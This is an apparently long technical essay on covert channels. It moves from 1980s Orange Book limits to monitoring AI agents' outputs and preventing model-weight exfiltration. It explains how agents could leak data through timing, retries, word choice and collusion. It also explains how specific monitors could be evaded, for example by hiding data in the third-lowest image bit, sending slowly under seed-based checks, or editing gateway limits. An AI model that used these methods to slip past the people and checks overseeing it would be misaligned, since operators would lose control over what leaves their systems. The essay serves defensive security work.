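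When every message required a proof, the median delay was 27.5 seconds. Tailor also tested a version that requires a proof for about one message in six, and messages without one took about a third of a millisecond to process. Requiring a proof for every message limits the channel's rate as a side effect. An agent with a free choice among four plans could send 2 bits every 27.5 seconds, or about 0.07 bits per second. In the faster version, the rate for most messages would depend mainly on how quickly the agent could write them.

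## Removing, slowing and auditing channels

Once developers know how fast a covert channel is, they can remove it, slow it down, or leave it open and log its use. Gligor describes all three responses, and each has some drawback for the system's legitimate users. They work fairly well for agents when the operator controls the resource that carries the signal, but are much less effective when the signal is in the content of a message that has to be sent.

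### Removing what programs share

A program cannot signal through a resource that it does not share with the receiver. Developers can avoid sharing memory by giving each security level a fixed portion, but one level may then run out while another has memory to spare. Dividing a resource sometimes has very little effect on performance. UNIX System V assigns names to the objects that programs use to exchange messages, and Gligor reports that developers can divide these names by security level without significantly slowing the system.

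Programs on a multiprocessor computer have to share the path to memory, but developers can make them use it at different times. Gligor describes a scheduler with a special mode that runs programs simultaneously only if they have the same security level, which makes the timing channels through shared memory harmless. If every waiting program has a different level, however, all but one of the processors sit idle. Administrators can limit this loss by turning the mode on only when they need it.

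An operator can remove some of an agent's channels in a similar way. In the earlier retry example, an agent signals to a website's owner by choosing how many times to request a page. The operator could have a gateway fetch the page, handle retries, and give the agent a saved copy if it asks again. The agent then no longer controls the number of attempts, but it can still signal by choosing whether to request the page at all. The saved copy may also be out of date.

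Cock, Ge and colleagues state that a well-designed kernel can provably eliminate storage channels, but that timing channels are still beyond formal analysis. They therefore spent 2,000 hours measuring two timing channels on seL4, a small, formally verified kernel. They tested several defenses, including cache coloring, which gives programs separate parts of the processor's cache.

### Noise and delay

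A little randomness makes some channels almost useless. Most systems give each new process the next number in a sequence. A receiver can start two processes and check whether their numbers are consecutive to learn whether the sender started one in between. Gligor puts this channel's bandwidth at 10 to 500 bits per second. Assigning the numbers at random can reduce it to almost nothing with negligible overhead, as long as there are enough numbers to choose from. A queue that numbers agents' tickets in order has the same weakness, and random ticket numbers would fix it.

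"Fuzzy time" applies the same idea to clocks. Programs see only a clock whose speed varies randomly, so a receiver can't measure delays precisely. On a VAX, a computer common in the 1980s, this reduced performance by 5 to 6 percent. It works only if the system controls the receiver's clock. A website that an agent contacts has its own clock, so the operator would have to randomize when the agent's requests leave.

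Developers can also run spurious processes that alter the shared variable at random, though these slow the machine. Even the reduction of about 75 percent mentioned earlier may not help much. The inode table channel would fall from 47.6 to 11.9 bits per second, and a 128-bit key would take 11 seconds to leak instead of 3.

Deliberate delays disrupt normal work least when they affect rare events. Tables seldom fill up, so developers can delay the error message for a full table without slowing ordinary work. Delaying an everyday operation, such as starting a process, would slow everyone. Gligor recommends making the delays adjustable, because the same channel runs faster on faster hardware.

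Choosing where to put a delay involves a tradeoff between covering every route and keeping operations fast. In UNIX, programs could use one status flag as a channel by at least nine routes through five operations. A delay in the low-level code shared by these routes covers them all, but it must be long enough for the fastest operation, so it slows the others more than necessary. Operators of agents face the same choice between a delay in each tool and one in a gateway that all the tools use. The gateway is less likely to miss a route, but it would add the same delay to a slow web search as to a quick file operation.

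The Orange Book also required developers to test whether their restrictions worked. Developers could estimate a channel's original bandwidth, but Gligor says testing always requires measuring the bandwidth that remains.

### The Pump

Confirmations are difficult to slow because programs need them to communicate reliably. An Unclassified program that sends messages to a Secret one needs to know whether they arrived, but the Secret program can then signal to it by varying how long it takes to confirm each message. *A Pump for Rapid, Reliable, Secure Communication* (Kang and Moskowitz, 1993) proposes a trusted device that sits between the two programs and buffers messages.

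The Unclassified program sends a message to the Pump, which confirms it as soon as the buffer has room. The Pump then passes the message to the Secret program and deletes it when that program confirms. The Secret program's confirmations never reach the Unclassified program, but the Secret program can still signal by letting the buffer fill up, since the Pump must then wait for it to confirm a message before confirming a new one.

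Suppose the Secret program makes room after d seconds to send a 0 and after 2d seconds to send a 1. This is the same code as the one-second and two-second replies in the earlier calculation, so the capacity is 0.694/d bits per second. With more choices of delay, the capacity approaches 1/d.

To weaken this signal, the Pump keeps a running average of the Secret program's recent confirmation times and adds random delays to its own confirmations so that they take about as long on average. If the Secret program slows down to fill the buffer, the average rises and the Pump slows the Unclassified program too. The random delays have no practical maximum, because the Secret program could otherwise send a clear signal by waiting longer than the maximum. Ordinary users see almost no slowdown, since messages still arrive about as fast as the Secret program can accept them.

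Kang and Moskowitz conclude that the Pump divides the worst-case capacity by the number of messages the buffer can hold. A 100-message buffer would reduce a channel of 10 bits per second to 0.1 bits per second. But their argument is partly informal. They did not fully analyze a sender that signals only by shifting the average, and said they "feel" that the bound holds in that case too.

The Pump suits the documentation agent in the earlier example, which may send questions to the payment agent but may not learn anything from it. The Pump could confirm that each question arrived, but it would not help if the documentation agent needed an answer in words.

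### Releasing outputs at predicted times

*Predictive black-box mitigation of timing channels* (Askarov, Zhang and Myers, 2010) describes a way to limit a timing channel without examining the program that produces the outputs. A mitigator delays the outputs so that their timing carries only a limited amount of information. It can meet any chosen limit, but it reduces performance.

A simple schedule shows how the total can stay small. Suppose the mitigator releases one output per second, and permanently doubles the interval whenever an output isn't ready on time. The receiver can learn only when each doubling happened. Over T seconds, the interval can double at most about log₂ T times, and each doubling can reveal at most about log₂ T bits through its timing. The total leak is therefore at most about

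(log₂ T)² bits

The leak grows only with the square of the logarithm of time, and comes to about 270 bits in a day and 620 in a year. A channel of 1 bit per second would carry more than 31 million bits in a year. Most of the leak can come early, though, and 270 bits are enough for two 128-bit keys.

However, a few slow steps delay everything afterward. Five late outputs would lengthen the interval from 1 second to 32. Zhang, Askarov and Myers (2011), in *Predictive mitigation of timing channels in interactive systems*, extended the method to servers with many clients and allowed predictions to depend on any public information. For an agent, this could mean separate schedules for web searches and file reads, if the observer is already allowed to know which tool the agent is using.

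### Why logs often fail to reveal a channel

Auditing leaves the channel at full speed and relies on the risk of detection to deter its use. The log must identify the sender and receiver, and investigators must be able to tell a signal from ordinary work. The Orange Book required systems to be able to audit known storage channels, but did not require anyone to turn it on.

Covert use is hard to audit mainly because it often consists of normal operations. A program may create a file for ordinary use or to send a 1. Some operations can either change or read a shared variable, depending on their settings. Standard logs did not record those settings, so investigators might not know which program was the sender. Logging the variables helps, but one operation may affect several channels at once, and a sender can use this to make its signal look like noise.

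Gligor notes that investigators can sometimes estimate how much a program sent, but generally not what it sent, because the program can encrypt the data first. They can confidently dismiss only an unbroken string of 0s or 1s as noise.

Retries in an agent's log are as ambiguous as pauses. If the payment agent requests a page four times, a reviewer can see from the log that the first three requests failed, but not whether the agent would have stopped at three if a customer's balance had been lower. Auditing barely slows the agent, but it takes reviewers' time and interrupts legitimate work when they suspect a signal that isn't there.

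### Restricting what an agent sends

Operators can apply the methods for removing and slowing channels directly to an agent's outputs:

| Measure | What the agent can still use to signal | Cost in usefulness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| A fixed menu of outputs | Its choice from the menu | The agent cannot give an answer that nobody anticipated |
| A normalized format, with standard spacing, spelling and field order | The content | The text loses deliberate formatting, and some code stops working |
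| Release on a fixed schedule | The content, and whether it sends anything | Urgent messages wait |
| A rate limit for each destination | The content of the messages within the limit, and its choice of destination | Legitimate bursts of work wait |

A schedule leaves a small channel open if the agent can skip a slot. If the payment agent may submit one correction a day, it can convey 1 bit a day by choosing whether to submit one. The gateway could close this channel by sending filler in the empty slots, but fake corrections would annoy the contractors who have to read them.

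A rate limit caps the number of messages without reducing how much data each one can hide. The operator also needs an overall limit, because an agent allowed to send five corrections a day to each of ten repositories can send fifty a day. The agent's choice of repository can also carry about 3.3 bits per correction, so it is safer for the operator to assign the repository.

### A monitor for outgoing messages

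Alfredo Metere describes a monitor that combines many of these measures in *An Application-Layer Multi-Modal Covert-Channel Reference Monitor for LLM Agent Egress*. The monitor is part of Enclawed, his company's software for running agents. He assumes that an attacker controls what the agent tries to send and when, but has not compromised the monitor or the machine it runs on. He also accepts that an agent can always leak one bit by choosing whether to send a message.

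All outgoing text passes through one point, where each stage can approve, rewrite, delay or cancel it:

| Stage | What it does |
| --- | --- |
| Canonicalizer | Removes invisible characters, replaces look-alike letters, and standardizes spacing and field order |
| Taint tracker | Blocks credentials and values marked as sensitive |
| Entropy scanner | Estimates how much hidden data the text could carry |
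| Replay sentinel | Flags repeated messages with only cosmetic changes |
| Noise injector | Evens out spacing and repeated punctuation |
| Semantic scrambler | Replaces synonyms, contractions and active or passive phrasing with one standard form |
| LLM scrambler | Has a language model rephrase the message |
| Timing scrambler | Adds a random delay |
| Behavioral invariants | Limit the number and volume of messages, and can release them at a fixed pace |
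| Cover traffic | Sends filler messages |

A deployment uses at most one of the two scramblers that reword text. Roger and Greenblatt studied paraphrasing as a defense in 2023, but Mathew and colleagues, cited in *Steganalysis of Adaptive Covert Collusion in Tool-Using Agent Populations*, later showed that hidden coordination can survive it.

The monitor also keeps a capacity ledger, which gives each destination an allowance of hidden bits that refills at a set rate. The entropy scanner deducts the amount of data each message could be hiding. For example, base64, a common way to write data as plain characters, can carry up to 6 bits per character, so a 100-character string uses 600 bits. At a refill rate of 1 bit per second, the allowance would take ten minutes to recover. When the allowance runs out, the monitor delays or cancels further suspicious messages.

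Metere measures the residual capacity by trying to get data past the monitor. An encoder hides random bits in a message, the monitor processes the message, and a decoder tries to recover the bits. The estimate is the mutual information between the hidden and recovered bits, corrected for small samples. It is 1 bit if the decoder always recovers the hidden bit, and 0 if its output is unrelated to the hidden bit.

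The text tests used 20 trials for each encoder and setting. By default, only the canonicalizer and taint tracker change or block messages, and most of the other stages just record what they find.

| Where the encoder hid the data | Reduction by default | Reduction with every stage enforcing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Invisible characters, look-alike letters or field order | 100% | 100% |
| Spacing, punctuation, synonyms or base64 text | 0% | 100% |
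| Time between messages | Not reported | 100% |

The monitor flagged every message in the second row even when it let the data through. For the timing channel, rounding the send times left about a fifth of the estimated bandwidth, and only releasing messages at a constant pace brought the estimate to zero.

The monitor reduces each color value in an image from 256 levels to 64, which erases data hidden in the two lowest bits. It also rounds the image's average brightness to one of eight levels, so the average can carry at most 3 bits per image. For audio, it removes sounds that people can't hear. The monitor skips these steps for images and audio with a trusted digital signature.

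Overall, 14 of the 15 encoders got nothing through with every stage enforcing, and the brightness encoder stayed within its limit.

At the strictest settings, constant pacing delays replies, and rewording can change the tone or a fine distinction in a contract. The entropy scanner deliberately overestimates, so it may hold up a harmless attachment. Even the default cleanup removes the zero-width non-joiner, which is part of normal Persian spelling, although Metere says the characters it removes have no legitimate use in agent text.

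### What fifteen encoders can prove

Tests with particular encoders can only establish a minimum for a channel's capacity. If all fifteen fail, a sixteenth might still succeed.

Metere's image defense erases the two lowest bits of each color value, which reduced both encoders that used those bits to chance performance. He acknowledges that an attacker who moved the data to the third-lowest bit could recover all of it. In a 128-by-128 image, one bit per pixel comes to 16,384 bits, enough for 128 encryption keys of 128 bits each. The image channel's residual capacity is therefore far from zero, even though the measured capacity was zero for the encoders tested.

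Ordinary-looking text probably has similar gaps. In Pandey and colleagues' experiment, the sender wrote several drafts and sent the one that matched a secret bit. None of the fifteen encoders does this. The semantic scrambler might disrupt that method by changing the wording, but an agent that knew the scrambler's rules could apply them to each draft before choosing.

The 3-bit limit on brightness is stronger because it comes from counting the possible levels. Trial encoders are still a good way to find mistakes in a defense, and Metere's benchmark makes it easy to add new encoders. An operator who needs a guaranteed maximum has to restrict the outputs enough to count them.

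### Checking the words a server sends

A compromised server could leak a model's weights by choosing words that encode them. Rinberg and colleagues limit this by checking the server's choices against a trusted copy of the model. The model gives each possible next token a probability, and the server picks one using random numbers generated from a starting value called a seed. A checker with the same model, text and seed should nearly always pick the same token.

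The match is imperfect because graphics processors can add numbers in different orders, which causes tiny rounding differences. When two tokens are almost tied, these differences can change which one the model outputs. In the experiments, only about 2 percent of tokens were uncertain in this way. An attacker who wants to avoid detection can therefore hide data only where the checker would accept more than one token. A position where it would accept k tokens can carry at most log₂ k bits.

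Rinberg and colleagues tested this on four open models, with 500 prompts and replies of up to 500 tokens. For Qwen3-30B-A3B, the checker left less than 0.5 percent of the original capacity while wrongly flagging under 1 percent of legitimate tokens. The researchers estimate that stealing a one-terabyte model would take more than 200 days instead of about one day. *Adversarial Entropy Inflation Against Gumbel-Based Inference Verification* (2026) reports that an attacker can halve this slowdown to a factor of about 100 by using prompts that produce more near-ties.

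Checking has little effect on ordinary users. The checker can process a finished reply in one pass, which is several times faster than generating it, and the operator can check a random sample of replies. The guarantee depends on a trustworthy checker and log, a sample that the attacker can't predict, and the absence of side channels such as timing.

An operator also has to decide when mismatches justify an alarm. In *Anytime-valid detection of LLM weight exfiltration*, Ortega-Fernandez, Kowalczyk and Warr (2026) tested an alarm that went off at the first token that Rinberg and colleagues' thresholds classed as dangerous. It went off in at least 98 percent of simulated streams of honest traffic. Their alternative combines weak evidence over many replies. A score starts at 1, rises when a reply contains a mismatch that rounding would not easily explain, and falls otherwise. The alarm goes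 off at 200, and the chance that honest traffic ever reaches that level is at most 1 percent if the traffic resembles the sample used to calibrate the alarm.

In the tests, this method raised no false alarms and caught every attacker who did not know the seed, typically within 6 to 14 replies. Attackers who knew the seed could escape detection by hiding data in near-ties and sending less of it. On Qwen3-30B-A3B, the method never caught an attacker who sent 0.03 bits per token, even after 250 replies. At that rate, sending a terabyte of weights would take more than 250 trillion tokens, but a 128-bit key would take only about 4,200.

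These checks apply to the server, so an agent's own choices would pass them. If the model tends to choose words that carry a message, the trusted copy will choose the same words. Rinberg and colleagues exclude attacks in which revealing the weights is the model's intended behavior. Output checking is therefore much better suited to detecting a compromised server than a model working against its operator.

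### Shielding server racks

Data could also bypass the monitored cables through radio signals, sound or power lines. *Suppressing Side Channels in an Untrusted Data Center via Retrofitted Defenses* (2026) proposes limiting these paths to around a kilobit per second. The paper comes from the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a nonprofit that works on risks from advanced AI. The proposal is meant for international agreements in which inspectors monitor a data center whose owner might cheat but wants to avoid getting caught.

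The limit comes from the Shannon–Hartley theorem, which gives the capacity of a channel with random noise:

C = B log₂(1 + S/N)

Here B is the width of the frequency band in hertz, S is the signal power and N is the noise power. Suppose a hidden transmitter can use a band 1 gigahertz wide. To hold it to 1,000 bits per second, inspectors must keep log₂(1 + S/N) at or below one millionth, so the signal can have at most about 0.7 millionths of the noise's power (−62 decibels). They can weaken the signal with metal enclosures and raise the noise with jammers. Because the limit comes from physics, it holds for any code the transmitter might use, as long as the measurements of signal and noise are right.

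Some existing enclosures weaken radio signals by 100 decibels, but server racks need openings for air, water, power and data. The proposed design therefore adds filters on the power lines, gaps that block vibration, and tanks where the cooling water falls through air so that it can't carry sound. Standard power filters still let low frequencies through. MIRI estimates that the 64 power cables of an eight-rack unit could together carry at least 640,000 bits per second. Inspectors would therefore also have to inject noise into the cables.

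MIRI estimates that parts would cost $35,000 to $150,000 for eight racks, or about 0.1 to 0.5 percent of their price. Guards and inspections would cost extra, and dismantling a sample of ten racks could destroy tens of millions of dollars' worth of hardware. These figures come from a three-week study, and nobody has built a prototype of the full design. The physics is well established, but it is much less certain that inspectors could find every hidden transmitter or maintain the shielding in a working data center.

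Limiting a channel's bandwidth makes sense mainly for protecting large amounts of data. At 5,000 bits per second, copying a model with 70 billion parameters would take more than three years. But even at 1,000 bits per second, sending a 128-bit encryption key would take only about an eighth of a second.

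## How much remaining leakage is acceptable

The acceptable rate depends on what the channel could carry, because a key takes much less time to leak than a model's weights. The Orange Book nevertheless offered one set of figures for every system, and justified them more by the computers of the time than by the secrets those computers held.

### Three figures from the 1980s

*A Guideline on Covert Channels* bases its advice on a trade-off. Reducing a channel's bandwidth below a certain rate usually slows the machine for legitimate users, so developers needed to know roughly what bandwidth counted as "high".

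| Bandwidth | Advice | Reason |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Above 100 bits per second | Too high for a system that anyone calls secure | Many terminals ran at about that speed |
| Below 1 bit per second | Acceptable in most settings | Such channels are often deep in the design and expensive to slow |
| Above 0.1 bits per second | The system should be able to audit their use, wherever possible | Auditing lets administrators detect and correct a serious leak |

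Channels between 1 and 100 bits per second were undesirable but not forbidden, because removing all of them could make some systems too slow.

At 100 bits per second, a program could copy out a document about as fast as a terminal displayed it. That comparison is outdated, because a home internet connection of 100 megabits per second is a million times faster and could transmit a one-terabyte model in 22 hours. The figure of 1 bit per second is more cautious, but it still allows almost 11 kilobytes a day, or four or five pages of plain text.

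Gligor, who wrote the 1993 guide for the National Computer Security Center (NCSC), restated the advice as a policy with a lower limit b and an upper limit B. Under this policy, administrators can ignore channels below b and should audit storage channels above it. Developers should remove channels above B or slow them to B, wherever possible. The Orange Book's figures set b at 0.1 bits per second and B at 1 bit per second, but Gligor admitted that these values "are not justified based on any specific policy". They were based only on the loss of performance and the speed of old terminals and typists.

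### Satellite images and session keys

Gligor uses two examples to show why the limits need a threat analysis, which considers what a system holds and who might want it. In the first, a system processes up to 10,000 classified satellite images of crops. Each image has 512 × 512 pixels of 8 bits, or about 2.1 million bits. A covert channel of 10,000 bits per second could leak one image in about 200 seconds, or about 18 in an hour.

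That is less than 0.2 percent of the collection, and copying all of it would take about 24 days. Gligor considers this threat negligible, partly because auditors would very likely notice a channel in use for that long. In this setting b could be 10,000 bits per second or more, 100,000 times the standard figure.

In the second example, a system generates 64-bit encryption keys that each last one login session of about eight hours. A channel of 0.1 bits per second, slow enough for administrators to ignore under the standard policy, leaks a key in 640 seconds. The thief can then use the key for most of the session, and auditors may well miss such brief use of the channel. Gligor suggests a B of about 0.002 bits per second, at which a key takes almost nine hours to leak.

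Both calculations understate the risk. The first treats all the images as equally valuable, but a thief who wants one particular image needs the channel for only 200 seconds. Gligor makes an exception for information about where the images came from, which may need separate processing by trusted software. In the second, the thief doesn't need to leak the whole key. Half of it leaks in about four and a half hours at 0.002 bits per second, and a modern computer can try all of the roughly 4.3 billion possible values of the other 32 bits. The limit would have to be well below 0.002 bits per second to protect the key for a full session.

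The receiver's clearance also matters. Gligor thinks leakage of 1,000 to 10,000 bits per second may be tolerable on a system that handles only Top Secret and Secret data, if nothing can leak below the Secret level. The same rate may be unacceptable if uncleared users share the machine.

Ranking channels by bandwidth alone can also put them in the wrong order. The processor-scheduling channels could reach 5 to 300 bits per second on fast workstations of the time, but senders had little control over the schedule and other programs added noise. The directory channel is noiseless, so it is easier to use but easier to audit. Gligor suspected that an attacker might prefer a noisy channel, such as the one through process numbers, because auditors would find it harder to prove its use.

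### The small message criterion

A rate can also be misleading when the secret is short, because a channel with zero long-run capacity can still deliver a few bits. The agent whose waits kept doubling used such a channel. *Covert Channels* (Moskowitz and Kang, 1994) therefore proposes a "small message criterion" to use alongside capacity.

The criterion has three parts:

- n, the length of the message in bits
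- τ, the time the message takes to leak
- ρ, the percentage fidelity with which it arrives

For an eight-hour session key, an operator might allow at most 16 bits to leak in eight hours with 99 percent accuracy. Moskowitz and Kang expect the criterion to become stricter as the data becomes more sensitive. They give no values for it, so the operator has to choose the number of bits, the time period and the accuracy.

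Fidelity is the hardest of the three to rely on. A sender can repeat a message until the receiver can correct the errors, so the operator has to count everything the receiver could work out by the end of the period. Some secrets are also usable with a few errors. If a 256-bit key arrives with three wrong bits, a thief who can test keys has fewer than 3 million combinations to try.

Moskowitz and Kang also show how quickly delays can grow as the bandwidth limit is lowered. In their example, a user at a low security level can update a database only if every user with a higher-level copy agrees. A Trojan horse at a high level can signal to the low-level user by refusing. The system can hide that signal by having users refuse at random, but this delays honest updates. The table applies their formulas to a system with 15 users.

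| Chance that each user refuses at random | Channel capacity per attempt | Average attempts for an honest update |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 0% | 1 bit | 1 |
| 10% | 0.15 bits | 5 |
| 20% | 0.03 bits | 28 |

At 20 percent, the database would be close to unusable, and the Trojan horse could still leak one bit roughly every 34 attempts. An operator who set the limit based only on the secret might find that no working system could meet it.

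### What an agent could take

Agents may have access to secrets of very different sizes. The table uses assumed sizes of one terabyte for a model (a trillion parameters stored at 8 bits each) and one kilobyte for a customer record.

| Asset | Size in bits | At 1 bit per second | At 1 kilobit per second | At 1 megabit per second |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Model weights | 8 trillion | 250,000 years | 250 years | 93 days |
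| Customer record | 8,000 | 2.2 hours | 8 seconds | 8 milliseconds |
| 256-bit key | 256 | 4.3 minutes | 0.26 seconds | 0.26 milliseconds |
| Yes-or-no fact | 1 | 1 second | 1 millisecond | 1 microsecond |

The Orange Book's limit of 1 bit per second is far too loose to protect the key. It is also far stricter than necessary for the weights, so an operator who slowed every channel to that rate to protect them would lose a lot of performance for very little extra safety.

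Leaks also take less time when agents work together. Ten thousand agents that each stay within 1 bit per second can send a combined 10,000 bits per second. If each could read a different part of the weights, they would need about 25 years to leak the whole model, which is probably still long enough because newer models would have overtaken the stolen one by then. But if all of them could read the key, they could leak it in about a fortieth of a second.

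### Compressed and partial copies

The table gives file sizes, but a thief may need much less data. Storing each parameter in 4 bits instead of 8 halves the time needed to steal the weights, usually with some loss of quality. Halving the time matters little if the theft would take 250,000 years, but it matters a lot if the theft would take 93 days.

Distillation, which trains one model on another's outputs, needs far less data than copying the weights. According to the ai.rud.is blog post *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), Anthropic counts a distillation attack as successful if it collects roughly 10,000 or more transcripts and the resulting model does substantially better on high-risk tests such as coding and hacking. If each transcript takes 10 kilobytes, the set is 100 megabytes, a ten-thousandth of the size of the weights, and would take about 13 minutes to send at 1 megabit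 per second. The thief would get an imitation with some of the original's abilities. A limit based on the size of the weights would not prevent this, and the transcripts could leave as ordinary replies to customers.

A quarter of a model's weights is probably of little use alone, because the model can't run without the rest. But a thief can keep that quarter and collect the rest later, so an operator shouldn't reset the count of leaked data at the end of each month.

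A thief may want only part of a customer record. A 16-digit card number holds at most about 53 bits, so it leaks in less than a minute at 1 bit per second. If the receiver already knows that a patient has one of eight diseases, 3 bits reveal which.

The effect of a partial key leak depends on the key's length. If half of a 64-bit key leaks, a thief can find the remaining 32 bits by trying every combination. If half of a 256-bit key leaks, 128 bits remain unknown, which is far too many for any computer to search. An operator can therefore tolerate a larger leak with longer keys.

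### Upload limits for model weights

Greenblatt's *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits* (2024) contrasts model weights with much smaller secrets, such as source code or the emails of dissidents. It suggests limiting the total data that leaves a company's inference servers, the machines that run the model for customers. In the best case, attackers who took over every server still could not get the weights out, and customers could use the model as usual.

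An upload limit can't be set arbitrarily low, because it has to let replies to customers through. In the discussion under *Preventing model exfiltration with upload limits*, a commenter imagined attackers hiding 128 bytes in each user session. At 10 million sessions a month, leaking a 0.64-terabyte model would take more than 40 years, but at a billion sessions a month it would take less than six months. The reply was that the normal output of a company's best model is reasonably likely to be similar in size to its weights, and that the method makes sense only if it is. If customers received a thousand times as much data as the weights contain, a limit high enough for them would be useless against theft.

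Rinberg, Carrell and colleagues return to this problem two years later in *Text Compression Can Help Secure Model Weights*, with the example of a processor that can send out only 100 gigabytes a day. Even an attacker with full control of the processor would need at least ten days to steal a one-terabyte model. The company running the model can't set the limit below what its customers need, but it can reduce that amount by compressing the text. If compression shrank replies to a tenth of their size, the company could lower the limit to 10 gigabytes a day, and the theft would take at least 100 days. Compression should help the company more than the attacker, because ordinary text is much more predictable than model weights.

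Anthropic has put a form of this idea into practice. In May 2025, its *Activating ASL-3 Protections* announced "preliminary egress bandwidth controls", which restrict how fast data can leave the secure environments where model weights are stored. ASL-3 is the company's name for a set of stronger protections that it first applied to Claude Opus 4. The controls also support detection, since security systems can block unusually heavy traffic.

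In a longer report on the same protections, Anthropic called the control experimental. It expected to lower the limits until even an attacker who had otherwise badly compromised its systems would find it very difficult to steal the weights before anyone noticed. It also thought it might eventually have to keep the weights on air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the outside. Setting the limits had already helped by making staff find out what data was leaving and why. The Orange Book required a similar search for covert channels before developers could slow them.

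The controls were still in use in 2026. Anthropic's February risk report lists them first among ten notable security measures and says they make theft of "multi-terabyte" weights slower and easier to detect. The August report lists them again, but ai.rud.is notes that Anthropic redacted caveats on six of the ten measures without revealing which six. Anthropic does not give a rate for the controls, so outsiders cannot calculate how long a theft would take.

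Progress toward air-gapping has been slower. In May 2026, Anthropic wrote in its safety roadmap that it doubited isolated networks were feasible within one or two years. By October 19 it had built prototype environments, mainly to measure how much isolation would reduce productivity, and planned to move some inference systems into isolated environments soon. It had not focused on physical security to the same degree. Isolation would leave fewer paths out, but an inference system still has to send replies, so the minimum set by customer traffic would remain.

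Anthropic's stated scope for these protections excludes state-sponsored attackers and insiders who have persistent access to systems that process the weights. An agent that maintains inference servers could have that kind of access, and the roadmap refers to "insiders (both human and AI)". The published case for the controls is therefore much stronger against outside criminals than against a model working inside the company.

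Detection makes the limit easier to choose, because the limit only has to hold until somebody responds. If a company needs 30 days to notice and stop a theft, it can allow total leakage of about 3 megabits per second without losing a one-terabyte model in that time. No realistic investigation would be quick enough to stop a key from leaking in four minutes.

### Four ways to count

An operator can set a leakage budget, an upper limit on the bits that may escape, over different periods and groups of agents:

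| Limit | Example | Where it works best | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Per second | 1 bit per second for each agent | Channels that are always open, such as a shared processor | The total grows with time and with the number of agents |
| Per task | 20 bits for each correction | Work with a clear start and end | An agent can spread a secret over many tasks |
| Per fleet | 3 megabits per second from all servers together | Weights, which many machines may hold | Someone has to keep a central count |
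| Per lifetime of the secret | 128 bits before the company replaces a key | Keys and other short secrets | The operator has to know who could have read the secret |

The payment agent could leak a 256-bit key in 13 corrections if each one hid 20 bits. If the agent decides how to divide its own work, it can also create more tasks, so the operator has to limit the number of tasks as well as the budget for each.

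A fleet limit can create a new covert channel. Suppose a gateway refuses all messages once the agents have used up a shared allowance. One agent can send a bit by choosing whether to use up the allowance, and another can read it by checking whether the gateway refuses its message. The disk quota channel in Millen's kernel worked the same way. Giving each agent a fixed share would close this channel, but busy agents could then not use what idle ones leave over.

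The lifetime limit comes closest to what the operator actually wants to know. If a secret matters for a time L and the operator can afford to lose m bits of it, the average rate has to stay below

R = m / L

If a company replaces a 256-bit key every day and can tolerate leaking 128 bits of it, the limit is about one bit every 11 minutes. Replacing the key every hour raises the limit to about one bit every 28 seconds without putting the key at greater risk. The company can't replace a patient's diagnosis, which may stay sensitive for life. No positive rate protects a yes-or-no fact for long, because the first leaked bit reveals it.

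All the agents that can read the secret share a single leakage budget. If 10,000 agents can read the daily key, each may leak only about a hundredth of a bit per day, and no practical delay could guarantee that limit. Keeping the key away from the agents would be much easier. A small trusted program could hold it and sign or decrypt data for them, much as Gligor suggested separate trusted processing for the most sensitive facts about the satellite images. The operator can still use the calculation to decide when to stop slowing channels and start removing access.

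### Who should choose the number

Gligor argues that nobody can set the right limits while designing or evaluating a system, because those limits depend on where people will use it. He leaves the decision to accreditors, the officials who approve a system for a particular setting. To help them, developers document each channel's bandwidth and, where practical, provide delays that administrators can adjust.

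A similar division would suit agents. Model providers and toolmakers can measure their own channels, but usually only the operator knows which secrets an agent can read and how long they will matter. The operator also has a reason to choose a generous limit, because delays slow its own work while much of the harm from a leaked record falls on its customers. Customers could reduce this conflict by writing a leakage budget into their contracts, or a company could give the decision to a security team that isn't responsible for the agents' productivity.

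The case for outside involvement is stronger for model weights, because a stolen model could harm people who have no contract with the company. Publishing the exact limit might help attackers plan, but an independent evaluator could check it in private. Anthropic has committed to embedding evaluators with more access to internal information than outsiders usually get, and plans to publish a policy proposal on such arrangements by December 15, 2026. These evaluators could compare the actual leakage rate with the size of the weights and the time staff need to respond.

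The agent should have no way to change the limit. An agent that can edit the gateway's settings could raise the limit, send what it wanted, and restore the old value.

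## What became of covert channel limits in computer security

Few computers ever had to stay below the Orange Book's limits. Millen recalls that the figures for acceptable rates were "just guidelines", which kept growing and changing. Most vendors also stopped below class B2, so they didn't have to search for covert channels.

### Few products and one expensive cancellation

Fewer than a dozen product lines reached the top three classes, B2, B3 and A1, even counting a few network components. Multics and Trusted Xenix, the successor to Secure Xenix, reached B2. The XTS-300 reached B3. Honeywell's SCOMP, the GEMSOS kernel and a Boeing network server reached A1.

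Government buyers gave vendors little reason to build systems rated above C2. A 1987 federal policy set C2 as the minimum that many shared systems had to meet by 1992. C2 has no mandatory access policy, so a vendor could sell to most agencies without considering covert channels.

Digital Equipment Corporation, then one of the largest computer makers, did aim for A1. Its VAX security kernel was a virtual machine monitor, software that lets several operating systems share one computer while keeping them apart (Karger, Zurko and colleagues, *A Retrospective on the VAX VMM Security Kernel*, 1991). Customers could have run Digital's standard operating systems on it, and the kernel was fast enough that its developers did much of their own work in virtual machines on it.

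Digital canceled the project in 1990, after field tests had begun, mainly for commercial reasons. It expected too few sales, and export controls on such secure systems shrank the market further. *Lessons from VAX/SVS for High-Assurance VM Systems* (Lipner, Jaeger and Zurko, 2012) includes the cancellation among the project's lessons, along with the effects of minimizing and verifying the code.

Fuzzy time, which Digital developed for this kernel, slowed it only slightly, and a customer who wanted the security would probably have accepted that. The engineering effort was a heavier burden, but only part of it went into covert channels. A1 also required a formal design and strict control over every change to the code, so the effort spent on covert channels is hard to separate from the rest. The cancellation is good evidence that A1 systems were hard to sell, but much weaker evidence that the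 bandwidth limits were the reason.

Proctor and Neumann proposed fundamental changes to multilevel computers, including a shared disk server with no covert channels. Millen says nobody built their design, and guesses that sponsors didn't want to give up the "comforting cliche" that it was impossible.

### From a separate requirement to a general search

The Common Criteria, an international standard, replaced the Orange Book around 1999, and the Department of Defense canceled the Orange Book in October 2002. The new standard has seven evaluation assurance levels, EAL1 to EAL7, which set how thoroughly evaluators examine a product. In version 2, covert channel analysis was a separate requirement that began at EAL5. Participating countries had agreed to recognize one another's certificates only up to EAL4, so makers of ordinary operating systems had little reason to seek a higher level.

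Version 3.1 dropped the separate requirement in 2006. Evaluators now consider covert channels as part of a general vulnerability analysis, in which they look for weaknesses that an attacker of a given skill could exploit. This is a reasonable way to find dangerous channels, but evaluators may never work out the bandwidth of a slow one.

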